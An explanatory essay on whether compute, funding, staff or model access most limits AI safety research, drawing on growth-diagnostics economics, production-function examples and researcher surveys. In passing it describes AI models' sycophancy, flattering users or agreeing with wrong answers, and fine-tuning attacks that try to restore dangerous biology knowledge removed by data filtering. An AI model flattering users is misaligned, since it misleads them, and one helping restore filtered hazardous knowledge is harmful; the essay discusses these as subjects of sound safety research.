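# Whether computing access or funding is the binding constraint on AI safety research

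## What limits AI safety research: the question and its terms

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm through misuse or malfunction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines safety in roughly this way. The field includes alignment (getting a model to use its abilities as people intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model when it produces an answer), evaluations (systematic tests of what a model can do and tends to do) and safeguards against misuse.

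Like most science, AI safety research needs people and money. It also needs time on specialised chips, and it needs AI models to study, some of which companies keep private. Governments, charities and companies can supply more of any of these. Some governments have started to build shared national computing resources for researchers, but money spent on a supercomputer can't be spent on grants or salaries. So it matters whether more people, money, computing or access to models would now produce the most extra research.

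### Three projects with very different needs

Some safety research needs hardly any computing. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) is about AI debate, a proposed way of supervising systems whose output is too complex for a person to check. Two AI systems argue about an answer, and a human judges only the small point on which the argument ends. In the paper's version, one debater, Alice, splits a claim into sub-claims, and the other, Bob, picks one to examine more closely.

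Suppose a claim counts as true if most of the published papers on a subject support it, and Alice says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, she has wrongly counted at least a sixth of all the papers as support. If Bob picks a paper at random from her two thirds, the probability that it is wrongly counted is at least (1/6)/(2/3), or one in four. Had Alice said 50 papers out of 99, a single wrongly counted paper could have made the claim false, and Bob would have had to check all 50. The rules therefore let him object that such an argument is too fragile, and Alice loses. The paper extends this to any way of combining sub-claims, and proves that no method can do substantially better if it can only ask the human judge questions.

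*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies how debaters could learn what is true from a judge's verdicts. It proves that, for some problems, a good learner makes at most *d* mistakes with a faultless judge, but *k* faulty verdicts force every learner to make a number of mistakes that grows in proportion to *d* times *k*. Both papers rely on definitions and proofs. A theorist may well use an AI model to look for a proof, but a chatbot subscription would cover much of that use.

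A behavioural test uses more computing, though the researcher need not own any of it. One such test could measure sycophancy, the tendency of models to flatter or agree with their users even when the users are wrong. A researcher could write 500 factual questions and send each to a model in two versions, one plain and one with a remark that the user believes a particular wrong answer. She then counts how often the remark turns a right answer into a wrong one. Sending each version ten times makes 10,000 queries. She sends them over the internet through an application programming interface (API), a set of rules that lets one program use another, and the model runs on its developer's machines. She needs a laptop, an account and enough money for the fees.

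Projects that train models from scratch are at the far end. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model stays ignorant of dangerous biology if the relevant texts are removed before training. The researchers trained several models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned), on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Some models were trained on the full collection of text and others on filtered versions. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training on up to 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with safeguards that developers add after training.

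The filtering alone took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips, which the researchers estimated was less than one percent of the computation used for training. Their computing budget was still limited, so they trained the models only until the models scored 50% on a public test of hazardous biology knowledge, and used the rest of the budget for filtering experiments.

### Who does the work, and with what

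University groups, nonprofits, government institutes and teams inside AI companies do most of this research, along with some individuals who live on grants. The groups overlap a good deal. *Deep Ignorance* has authors from the nonprofit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, while Li and colleagues work at two American universities and Google DeepMind.

They all draw on six inputs, in different mixtures. Researchers choose the questions and interpret the results. Engineers make experiments run, and larger experiments depend on them more. In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) point out that spreading one training run over many chips takes specialist skill, and that hardware fails mid-run and has to be repaired by hand. They add that doctoral students, who often work alone or in small teams, rarely have a specialist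 to help them. Data can also be an obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, needed expert-labelled biology documents for one of their filters. Money differs from the other inputs because its use in research is to buy them.

Compute is the processing time on specialised chips used to train, run or examine an AI model. Bengio and colleagues use the word more broadly, to include hardware, software and data centres. The usual chip is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, which was designed for computer graphics but also suits the huge numbers of parallel calculations that AI models need. A GPU-hour is one GPU in use for one hour. The filtering run in *Deep Ignorance* used 80 × 36 = 2,880 H100-hours. Multiplying that by a hundred would not give the compute used for training, because the first stage of the filter was a keyword search that ran on ordinary processors, and the H100s may have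 been idle for part of the time.

A GPU-hour represents more computation on a fast chip than on a slow one. In *Resource Democratization*, a survey of AI researchers in the United States, Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024) measured compute in GPU-hours, though they acknowledged that academics might be using cheaper and slower chips than people in industry. They still preferred GPU-hours to dollars, because a researcher whose university has already paid for its machines may truthfully report a cost of zero.

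How much compute a project needs depends mostly on what it does to a model. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model and uses the most compute, because the model learns patterns from an enormous amount of data. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further, usually by a much smaller amount. Inference is running the model to get outputs, which is all that the sycophancy test requires. *Deep Ignorance* pretrained models, attacked them by fine-tuning, and ran them to test what they had learned.

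The remaining input is model access, which varies in degree. An outsider may only be able to send text to a company's model and read the reply. Some research requires retraining the model or examining its internal states as it runs. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so a researcher with enough compute to run it can do all of this without asking. Any of this work on a model that a company has not released requires the company's agreement.

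### What makes a constraint binding

Each of these inputs is short somewhere, so the useful question is which shortage holds research back most. Economists use the term "binding constraint" for the input whose increase would raise output most, starting from what people already have.

The idea owes its place in policy largely to development economics. Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005), in *Growth Diagnostics*, objected to the habit of handing poor countries long lists of reforms. Governments can manage only a few at a time, they argued, and many items on such lists have little to do with what is holding the particular country back. They imagine an economy with many distortions, such as taxes or market failures, and write τ<sub>j</sub> for the size of distortion *j*. The effect on average welfare *u* of a small change in it is

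$$\frac{du}{d\tau_j} = -\lambda_j + \sum_i \lambda_i \frac{\partial(\mu_i^s - \mu_i^p)}{\partial \tau_j}$$

The first term, λ<sub>j</sub>, is the direct gain from slightly reducing the distortion. The sum covers the side effects on every other distorted activity, where μ<sup>s</sup> and μ<sup>p</sup> are the activity's marginal value to society and to private actors. Those side effects can cancel or even reverse the gain, and nobody can work out most of them beforehand. So the authors advise reformers to look for the largest λ, because side effects are less likely to undo a large direct gain.

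In optimisation, the shadow price of a constraint, λ, is the gain from relaxing that constraint by one unit. The shadow price of a GPU-hour is therefore the extra research that one more GPU-hour would bring. Extra compute can also have side effects. For example, a donated cluster of chips may leave a group worse off if it takes up all the time of the group's only engineer.

Whether compute or staff limits a group's research can depend on how much compute it already has. In a hypothetical group of five researchers, each project takes one researcher six months and 2,000 GPU-hours. With 4,000 GPU-hours for the half-year, the group finishes two projects, and a sixth researcher would add nothing. With 20,000, it finishes five, and a sixth researcher would add another project while more compute would add nothing. Real groups can adapt by using a smaller model or running fewer repeats, so extra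 compute seldom adds nothing, and the question becomes whether compute or another researcher would add more.

A resource can be scarce without being a binding constraint. Experts who can label documents about dangerous biology are presumably rare, but their scarcity doesn't slow down a researcher who is testing for sycophancy. In an economic example from Hausmann and colleagues, a country may tax foreign borrowing very heavily, yet lifting the tax may do almost nothing for growth if the country lacks investments worth making.

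Another sign of a binding constraint is a high price. Harvard's Growth Lab, which applies the method in its field projects, treats price as a clue because a resource that is a binding constraint is usually scarce and therefore expensive. But a high price doesn't reliably show that a constraint is binding. Electricity can be expensive because fuel is, even in a country where something else is holding firms back. *Is Electricity Supply a Binding Constraint to Economic Growth in Developing Countries?* (McCulloch and Zileviciute, 2016) examines how far very high electricity prices reflect a binding constraint. An hour on an H100 could likewise be expensive without being what a given laboratory most needs.

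The last is a frequent complaint, most obviously about lack of money. In *Finance as the Binding Constraint to Growth*, Cheston, Cunningham and colleagues review more than a decade of growth diagnostics and report that a shortage of finance is often harder to disprove than to prove. They think finance has often received more attention than it deserved. Something similar is probably true of research, where people see almost any difficulty they face as a lack of funds.

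### A shortage of compute, or of money?

Once the Growth Lab's researchers have found a constraint, they ask why it exists and why nobody has removed it. For compute, the answer may be a lack of money, since cloud companies rent out chips and a university group with a larger grant could rent more of them. Besiroglu and colleagues name limited funding as a key reason academics have less compute than industry. If so, a funder could help a researcher who says she lacks compute at least as well by giving her money as by giving her compute.

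A shortage of computing access is distinct from a shortage of funding only if something limits how readily money can be turned into computing time. Suppliers may ration chips, so that a buyer cannot get as many as she wants at the going price. The rules of a grant might allow spending on salaries but not on cloud computing. A government that buys computing time for thousands of researchers at once may pay less per hour than any of them would alone, so the time is worth more to them than the cash it cost. A group may also have money for chips but nobody who can run them, though the shortage is then of engineers. How much each of these matters depends partly on theory and partly on facts about markets and grant rules.

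People who have thought about the problem give four main answers.

Some consider computing access the main constraint. Besiroglu and colleagues want national computing infrastructure that gives priority to interpretability, safety and security. They argue that companies may leave such work undone and that academics cannot scrutinise large models without large amounts of computing power. The American plan for a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) rests on a similar belief, and Gelles and colleagues put the amount at stake in recent proposals for it at $2.25 billion.

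Others think funding matters more than computing access, because researchers can spend money on chips, salaries or labelled datasets as a project requires, and they usually know better than funders which of these they lack.

A third camp holds that the binding constraint is people. Compute is of little use without researchers with good questions and engineers who can carry out the work, and Gelles and colleagues warn that compute subsidies that ignore shortages of talent and data could widen the inequalities they are meant to narrow. The essay *How to turn money into AI safety?* reports, admittedly as hearsay, that donors had money they would happily have spent on safety but did not, because trained people, research groups or the capacity to vet applicants seemed to be lacking.

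The fourth answer is model access. If a company withholds its most capable model, outsiders cannot look inside it, however many GPU-hours they have. Besiroglu and colleagues also recommend third-party audits and structured access, in which a company lets outsiders study a model on set terms.

These answers conflict less than they seem to, because the people who give them often have different researchers in mind. The debate theorists would probably gain more from another colleague than from any amount of compute. The sycophancy researcher can't continue her work if the developer closes her account, and a group that wants to repeat *Deep Ignorance* with a model ten times the size needs an amount of compute that few university budgets were designed to cover. A safety team inside an AI company can have access to both chips and models and still be short of experienced staff.

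The binding constraint can also change. In *Getting Out of the Rut*, which is about growth diagnostics, the World Bank officials Leipziger and Zagha speak of tackling the one or two binding constraints "as they emerge over time". In AI, a rise in chip prices, a new open-weight model or a large new donor could each change the order of constraints within months. Gelles and colleagues sent out the main round of their survey in June 2022, to AI researchers of every kind, only some of whom work on safety.

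## Theory: when computing time helps more than money

A group that can rent all the chips it wants has no reason to prefer $150,000 worth of GPU-hours to $150,000 in cash, and may well prefer the cash.

To make this exact, let *L* be the number of researchers in a group, *K* its GPU-hours per year, and *f*(*L*, *K*) the research they produce. A researcher costs *w* a year and a GPU-hour costs *r*, so with a budget *B* the group must keep *wL* + *rK* at or below *B*. Write *f<sub>L</sub>* for the extra research from one more researcher and *f<sub>K</sub>* for the extra research from one more hour. A group that spends its budget as well as it can ends up with

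$$\frac{f_L}{w}=\frac{f_K}{r}=\lambda$$

Here λ is the shadow price of money, the extra research that one more dollar would bring. If a dollar spent on chips produced more research than a dollar spent on salaries, the group would move money into chips until the difference disappeared. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) applies the same condition to AI companies. The condition implies that the budget is the binding constraint for a group that can buy both inputs freely, since neither compute nor people limits it more than the other.

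Now suppose the group can buy only so many hours, and can't sell any that a donor gives it. The value of one more donated hour becomes

$$f_K=\lambda r+\mu-\nu$$

The first term, λ*r*, is the value of receiving the hour's price in cash. The shadow price of the purchase limit is μ, and the shadow price of being unable to sell is ν. Each is zero unless its limit binds. An hour is therefore worth more than its price in cash only when μ is larger than ν.

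### One team, with cash or with hours

A hypothetical team has $1,000,000 a year. Each researcher costs $250,000 and needs 20,000 hours on H100 chips, which add $60,000 at $3 an hour. We assume for now that the team needs researchers and computing time in fixed proportions, so a researcher with half the hours gets half as much done and spare hours are useless. A fully equipped researcher costs $310,000, and the budget supports 3.23 of them (the fraction is someone part-time).

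Suppose a donor offers the team either 50,000 hours of computing time or their value in cash, $150,000. With the cash, the team has $1,150,000 and supports 3.71 researchers. It supports the same number with the hours, because it would have used more than 50,000 hours anyway and can put the money it saves on chips toward salaries.

When the gift is larger, cash helps more than computing time. Cash of $600,000 raises the team to 5.16 researchers, while 200,000 hours raise it only to 4. The team's own $1 million covers salaries for at most four people, who use 80,000 hours between them, so the other 120,000 hours go unused. In this example, 80,000 hours is the largest gift of computing time that is as good as cash.

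The ranking reverses if the team can't buy more than 20,000 hours at any price. It can then support only one researcher and has $690,000 left that it can't usefully spend, so another $150,000 wouldn't help. A gift of 50,000 hours would bring its total to 70,000, enough to support 3.5 researchers. Each extra hour is worth about five times as much under this limit as it was when the team could buy freely.

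Cash is at least as good as computing time unless compute is rationed, the provider can supply it for less than the market price, or rules prevent the team from spending a grant on it. This assumes the team spends its money well. A funder who thinks researchers undervalue large experiments, or who cares more than they do about a particular kind of work, may give computing time because it is hard to use for anything else.

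### How the exceptions work

A high price alone does not make computing time more useful than its value in money, as a purchase limit can. If the price of an hour doubles to $6, the team can afford only 2.70 equipped researchers, but a gift of either 50,000 hours or $300,000 would raise that to 3.51. A promise of hours does protect the team against price increases. If the donor had instead promised $150,000, the price of 50,000 hours before the increase, the team would reach only 3.11. Long waits for chips have some of the effect of a purchase limit, since an hour that arrives after a student's funding has run out is of little use to her. How often this happens depends on the market's prices and queues.

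The provider's costs matter because the funder has a budget too. If a national computing centre can supply an hour for $1.50, $120,000 of public money buys the 80,000 hours that take the team to 4 researchers, whereas the team would need $240,000 in cash. The cost per hour has to include staff, electricity, the building and the time chips stand idle, so a large centre doesn't necessarily have this advantage. If the centre could rent its chips to someone else for $3 an hour, each hour it gives the team costs $3. The gift also has to suit the team. The 200,000 hours that took it to 4 researchers were worth only $240,000 to it, or $1.20 each, so a provider that paid $1.50 for each hour would have done better to send cash.

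University overhead is a less obvious barrier. American universities add a percentage to most grant spending for buildings and administration. The University of Connecticut's *Indirect Costs* gives rates of 62.5% for the first year of a grant and 63.5% for the next four. Equipment is exempt. In the Association of American Universities' *Costs University Research Background Brief*, a sample grant budget adds 50% to salaries and supplies but nothing to $60,000 of equipment.

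Universities normally charge overhead on services, including cloud computing, but some have made exceptions. The University of Illinois' *Modified Total Direct Costs (MTDC)* explains that the university chose to waive overhead on cloud services and on its own shared cluster so that researchers could choose between them on technical grounds. This waiver is not among the exclusions in the federal rules. UC San Diego's *Managing Sponsored Project Funds* exempts cloud computing on federal grants if researchers buy it through the university's contracts with Amazon, Microsoft or the university's supercomputer centre. Researchers there pay overhead on equipment they rent, but not on equipment they buy or lease with an option to buy. Rules that charge overhead on renting but not on buying give a group a reason to own chips even when renting would suit it better.

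Suppose the invented team has to pay 62.5% overhead on salaries and cloud hours out of its million. It then supports 1.99 researchers. An extra $150,000 in cash raises this to 2.28, while 50,000 donated hours raise it to 2.46 if they carry no overhead. With a waiver of overhead on cloud hours like the one in Illinois, cash gives 2.47 and the hours 2.46, so the advantage of computing time disappears. Even without the waiver, the advantage is not all a gain to research, because the university collects about $58,000 less when the help comes as hours and still has to pay for its buildings. The advantage would also shrink if overhead rates fell. The federal government capped the administrative part at 26% in 1991, and Attain Partners' *Indirect Cost Rates & Recovery* (2026) describes continuing attempts to limit what universities can recover.

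Grant rules can have exactly the same effect as a compute shortage. If a funder caps this team's compute spending at $60,000, the team is back to 20,000 hours and one equipped researcher, however many chips are for sale. Donated hours would help, but removing the cap would help about as much and cost nothing, because the team could again equip 3.23 researchers with its existing budget. A group faces a milder version of this problem when it must fix its budget a year ahead and can't move money between categories once it learns what an experiment needs.

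Some experiments show nothing below a certain size. The *Deep Ignorance* project, for example, presumably needed models capable enough to learn some dangerous biology without its filters, since otherwise it could not have tested whether the filters worked. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an essay from the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill point out that testing whether a new method works at the scale of the largest models takes enough compute to train one, which few organisations have.

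If an experiment has a minimum useful scale, that affects how a funder should divide help more than whether the help should be money or computing time. If an experiment needs 100,000 hours, ten groups with 10,000 hours each will learn nothing, while one group with all of them may learn a lot. A $300,000 grant would work just as well if the group can buy the hours with it. Computing time is better than money here only if large blocks of connected chips are harder to rent than scattered ones, or if grants of the necessary size don't exist.

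### When researchers and chips can replace each other

Fixed proportions are an extreme assumption, because a researcher with few chips can make up for some of the shortage by planning her experiments more carefully, and one with plenty can try every setting and save herself the thought. Economists commonly describe such trade-offs with a formula that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

$$F(K,L)=\left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}+(1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

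*F* is the research effort that results from compute *K* and labour *L*, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a group that minimises its costs will use σ% more compute per researcher. As σ approaches zero, the formula approaches one in which the inputs must be used in fixed proportions. When σ is 1, it becomes the Cobb–Douglas form, *K*<sup>γ</sup>*L*<sup>1−γ</sup>. The inputs are complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

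The differences are large when one input grows much faster than the other. Suppose γ is one half, both inputs start at 1, and a group gets ten times the compute but no more people. Its output rises by a factor of 4.3 if σ is 2, 3.2 if σ is 1, and 1.8 if σ is 0.5. In the last case, even unlimited compute could at most double output.

The invented team's results change too. The table still measures its research in equipped researchers, and sets γ so that the unaided team's purchases and its output of 3.23 stay the same.

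| Chips for sale | Size of gift | Fixed proportions: cash | Fixed proportions: hours | σ = 1: cash | σ = 1: hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As many as wanted | $150,000 or 50,000 hours | 3.71 | 3.71 | 3.71 | 3.71 |
| As many as wanted | $600,000 or 200,000 hours | 5.16 | 4.00 | 5.16 | 4.78 |
| At most 20,000 hours | $150,000 or 50,000 hours | 1.00 | 3.50 | 3.28 | 3.71 |

When σ is 1, cash and hours still rank in the same order in every row, but the gaps between them are much smaller. A team that can't get chips hires more people instead, so rationing hurts it less and donated hours help it less. The case for donated compute is therefore strongest where chips are rationed and researchers can't work around the shortage.

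### What the spending of AI companies suggests

Little is known about the value of σ in AI research. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) assumes it is 1 in its growth model and checks whether a lower value would change the results. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI as saying it knows of no good estimate, and uses indirect evidence from other industries.

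Whitfill and Wu (2025) made a first attempt to estimate σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. They wanted to know whether AI systems that do AI research could speed up progress without more chips. They used 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had no direct measure of research output, so they estimated σ from spending. Computing became much cheaper relative to staff over the period, and the more companies increased their compute per employee in response, the higher the estimate of σ.

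Done this way, σ comes out at 2.58, which would make compute and researchers easy to exchange. Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version, in which a company needs experiments close in size to its best models, and raw compute matters only through the number of such experiments it can run. They define that number as

$$E=x\,\frac{K_{\text{res}}}{K_{\text{train}}}$$

where *K*<sub>res</sub> is compute for research, *K*<sub>train</sub> is compute for training the company's models, and *x* is the benefit of being able to learn from smaller experiments. If a run a thousandth of the full size is informative enough, *x* is 1,000. With *E* in place of raw compute, the estimate of σ falls to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which means fixed proportions.

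Data from the same companies support opposite conclusions because the price of an hour of compute fell while the price of an experiment with the largest models rose. If an hour falls to half its price but the largest models need ten times as many hours, an experiment at that scale costs five times as much. The companies spent a growing share of their money on compute throughout. This is a sign of substitutes if compute is priced by the hour, because it was getting relatively cheaper, and a sign of complements if it is priced by the experiment, because it was getting relatively more expensive.

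Neither number deserves much confidence. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. Most seriously, Whitfill and Wu relied on one press report of how OpenAI divided its compute in 2024 to assume that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which 90% of research and development compute was used for experiments and only 10% for final training runs.

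A wrong ratio would do little harm if it had stayed constant. But the assumption also means that the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in the data, so the second estimate reflects how little headcount responded to relative prices after accounting for training compute. The first estimate is also fragile, because it drops to 0.89, just on the complements side of 1, when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute differently. They still describe their results as qualitatively similar in all their checks. A year later, both co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which calls the findings inconclusive.

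The share of its budget that a company spends on compute also doesn't show whether compute is the binding constraint. Ho and Whitfill guess that compute takes about two thirds of research spending at leading AI companies. On the usual assumptions, 1% more compute would then raise research effort by about 0.67%, and 1% more researchers by about 0.33%. But 1% more compute costs twice as much as 1% more researchers, so an extra dollar adds the same research effort whether the company spends it on compute or researchers.

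Experiments would provide better evidence. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and seeing what they achieve. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomising both labour and compute or, much more cheaply, asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The managers' answers might not reveal much about σ. With equal weights on the two inputs, doubling only the compute raises output by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 46% if σ is 2, and few managers can judge their own progress that finely. Asking about ten times the compute would separate the two cases better, but managers would have to imagine something further from their experience.

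### What carries over to safety research

The numbers don't apply to AI safety research because they describe four companies whose main business was building more capable models, and which could choose how much to spend on chips and staff.

The reason for the disagreement does apply to safety research. If safety findings on small models hold for large ones, a group with good ideas and few chips can make a lot of progress, and another researcher may be worth more to it than another 20,000 hours of computing time. If the behaviour that matters appears only in the largest models, the compute needed grows with every new generation, and clever planning can't replace it. The answer probably differs between topics. It hardly matters for the debate theorists, since γ is close to zero in their work. For a project that pretrains models, *x* may be the most important number, but nobody has measured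 it for safety research.

AI agents complicate this, because compute can now do some of the researchers' work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates the compute that runs experiments, which may be a strong complement to researchers, from the compute that runs automated researchers, which replaces them. The second use is growing fast. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running models to write code internally had grown 100-fold in six months (quoted by Cunningham and colleagues). The invented team could use some of its 120,000 wasted hours to run coding agents. Donated hours would then be more like extra staff, at least for tasks that agents do well.

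University groups need a different method. Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025) note in *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* that scientists often don't buy their inputs, so their spending reveals little about what they need. The three economists instead surveyed American professors in all fields, with 4,003 usable responses, and offered them hypothetical trades. The median professor would give up 10 cents of salary for a dollar of research funding, and $68 for one hour less of administrative duties. Dividing the second figure by the first suggests that an hour free of administration is worth about $680 in research funding, though this is rough, and part of the $68 must be dislike of paperwork.

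*Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023) found that researchers would accept about $35,000 less funding for each extra year in which to spend a grant. A similar survey of safety researchers could measure how much grant money they would accept in place of 50,000 H100-hours. If a researcher asked for much more than the hours cost to rent, something other than her budget would be limiting her access to them. If she would accept much less, she has better uses for the money than compute.

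## Surveys: what researchers say holds them back

No published survey seems to have offered AI safety researchers a choice between GPU-hours and money. Several groups have asked simpler questions of AI researchers in general. In one survey, Gelles and three colleagues at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, compared compute directly with talent and data.

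### The Georgetown survey

The survey team started with a list of 27,172 people at American institutions who had published in one of 20 leading AI journals or conferences between 2016 and 2021. Academics are overrepresented in those venues, so the team added 3,894 people with AI jobs in companies, found through LinkedIn. It received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones, and used both. If all of these people were invited, about 1.7% replied.

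A random sample of 410 would give percentages accurate to within about five points, but with so few replies, the bigger worry is who chose to answer. Researchers short of compute may have been more likely to fill in a questionnaire about it, in which case the survey overstates the shortage. Two thirds of the complete responses came from academics and 29% from industry. CSET's public repository, *Compute Survey 2022*, contains the questionnaire and the analysis code. The university's ethics rules keep the raw answers private, so outsiders can't check whether people in a particular line of work answered differently.

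Respondents first named the project from the past five years that had contributed most to their field, then rated what had mattered to its success. Specialised knowledge, talent or skills were very or extremely important to 90% of respondents, large amounts of compute to 52% and unique data to 51%. For two thirds of them, this was also their most compute-intensive project, which makes the gap more striking. But these ratings are weak evidence about which constraint is binding, because people can value something highly and already have plenty of it. A group with excellent staff and no chips could still rate talent highest.

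Another question measured more directly how respondents would use additional money. They said what they would spend it on first if their current project's budget doubled. Just over half (52%) chose people (researchers, programmers or engineers), about a fifth chose compute, and a similar share chose collecting or cleaning data.

Even an answer that puts hiring first is ambiguous, because people are expensive. The hypothetical team in the previous section, when it can buy all the chips it wants, is no shorter of staff than of compute, yet it would spend 81% of a doubled budget on salaries. Academics also have less reason to spend project money on chips, because their computing may come from another budget. In the survey, 82% of them used on-premises machines, and 46% used nothing else.

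The changes researchers had been forced to make are better evidence of what holds them back. Over the previous two years, 43% of respondents had not rejected any project for lack of compute. Respondents rejected and abandoned projects more often for lack of data or available researchers than for lack of compute, and these differences were much too large to be due to chance.

However, insufficient compute had led 76% of respondents to revise a project at least "sometimes", and Gelles and colleagues found no significant difference between shortages of compute and of researchers as reasons for revising. So a shortage of compute seems to make researchers scale projects down more often than abandon them. A student who lacks the compute for five runs of a large model might do two runs of a smaller one. How much research is lost that way depends on whether the smaller version still answers the question,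 which respondents weren't asked.

The averages also hide a minority who were much more concerned about compute. People who used the most GPU-hours were the most worried that a lack of compute would stop them contributing over the next decade, and academics among these heaviest users worried more than anyone. Heavy users had changed their plans for lack of compute more often, and according to CSET's summary of the results, they were also more likely to make compute their first budget priority. These groups were small, but the pattern suggests that if a government offered free computing time to everyone, the people who came forward would mostly be those who already use a lot of it.

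University and company researchers differed less than the team had expected from the policy debate. Academics reported using about as many GPU-hours as people in industry for their most demanding project, though they had paid less for them. Academics were more likely to say that their needs had outgrown their access over the past two years, but they weren't significantly more worried about the future. Most did not name compute as a major reason they might leave for a company.

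### Grants or computing time?

Gelles and colleagues also asked respondents which of five kinds of government help would be useful, and let them choose more than one. Respondents chose grants 325 times, compute 268, data 238, technical staff 148, and guidelines and standards 124.

Grants came first, as theory predicts for people who can rent chips if they have the money. But the list didn't include amounts. Someone who ticked both might have preferred $10,000 in cash to $100,000 worth of computing time, or the reverse, so we can infer little from the counts about how much of one researchers would trade for the other. Compute was popular even among people whose other answers indicated more pressing shortages. Gelles and colleagues suggest this is because researchers can use compute for any computation, whereas a government might send them technical staff they would not have chosen.

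Of the 85 people who commented on a national AI resource, 38 mentioned compute, and most of those thought it would help. Eight doubted that a compute-heavy approach would bring much progress, and five doubted that government machines would stay accessible and up to date. A few pointed out that moving work to an unfamiliar system takes time, and asked for staff to help with it. One supporter of grants argued that governments are bad at predicting what researchers will need and should let researchers decide.

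In AIhub's interview *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?* (2024), Gelles and Kinoshita, two of the survey's authors, add that many researchers wanted money mainly to avoid bureaucracy. The previous section's comparison of cash with hours left out this burden. Applying for computing time takes work whether or not the application succeeds. So does applying for a grant, but researchers who compare the two may be picturing a grant already in hand and overlooking the work of getting it.

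### Researchers who had already adapted

In the same interview, Gelles and Kinoshita said they had expected compute to come first. On reflection, they thought that academics without much compute "have already figured out how to work without it", because they had settled in subfields and on projects that need little. One respondent described doing this: "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things". This adaptation is the most important reason for caution about the survey.

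Surveys can miss a compute constraint when researchers have already changed topics because of it. Suppose 40 of 100 doctoral students would most like to study how models acquire their behaviour during pretraining, but their universities can't supply the chips. Thirty of them switch to topics that need fewer chips and build careers there. Some years later, all 100 are asked in a survey whether they have rejected a project in the past two years for lack of compute. The 30 truthfully answer no, and only the ten who kept to their original topic answer yes. Compute therefore seems to hold back 10% of the group, although it has changed the work of 40%.

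This matters less to a funder who wants more results next year from the people now in the field. For her purposes the survey is roughly right, because the 30 would need time to return to their original interest even if they got the chips tomorrow. It matters more for a national computing resource, which lasts longer than a year and can influence what the next students choose to study. Gelles and Kinoshita say their results don't rule out large benefits for the next set of researchers, or for problems nobody can work on now.

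The bias also affects answers about constraints other than compute. A professor with two students doesn't plan a project that needs ten engineers, so she never rejects one for lack of engineers. Selection probably hides more of the compute shortage than of the engineer shortage, because subfields differ in how many chips they need and young researchers can choose one that fits the computing they have access to. But no one has measured either effect, and correcting the survey for only one would be a mistake.

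The survey is also dated, since its main round took place five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. At that time, 59% of respondents strongly agreed that more compute had driven the past decade's progress in AI, but only 40% expected it to drive the next decade's. The corresponding figures for better algorithms were 31% and 53%.

Demand for compute hasn't slackened since then, whatever algorithms have contributed. Allen and Taufer (2026) report in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* that the compute used to train notable AI models has been doubling roughly every five months, and that companies built nearly 90% of the notable models of 2024. If more researchers now study large models, more of them resemble the heavy compute users of 2022, who worried most.

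Grants have also become harder to get. According to Allen and Taufer, the US National Science Foundation funded 19% of proposals in the 2025 financial year, down from 26%, while its total funding held steady. Both shortages may have worsened since 2022, and the survey can't show which worsened more.

### Two surveys that seem to disagree

Other surveys suggest that access to compute is worse. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (Lee, Puerto and colleagues, 2023) reports a July 2021 survey of 312 people in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text and speech. The researchers recruited them by writing to members of the field's main professional association and advertising on Twitter. In the previous year, 57.4% had been unable to run experiments that were important for one of their projects because they lacked computing resources.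 Of the 229 who said how many GPUs they had, 62% had fewer than eight.

Fifteen respondents had more than 100 GPUs each and together held 86% of all the GPUs reported. This concentration skews any average, and it helps explain why Lee and colleagues, like the CSET team a year later, found no significant gap between academia and industry. A few people at large companies had enormous resources, while many of their colleagues had about as much as a professor. Researchers at small companies reported some of the lowest numbers of GPUs but the least trouble running their experiments, so GPU counts alone are evidently not enough to tell whether a researcher needs more.

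Part of the need came from reviewers, the researchers who judge whether a paper deserves publication. In the previous three years, 30% of respondents had been asked for additional experiments that they couldn't afford, and most thought the requests unjustified. They are not neutral judges of that, but if the requests really were unnecessary, journals and conferences could relieve some of the shortage at no cost by asking reviewers to justify them, as 84% of respondents wanted. A third of respondents also said that they often or always lacked the resources to reproduce earlier results, a problem most common among students.

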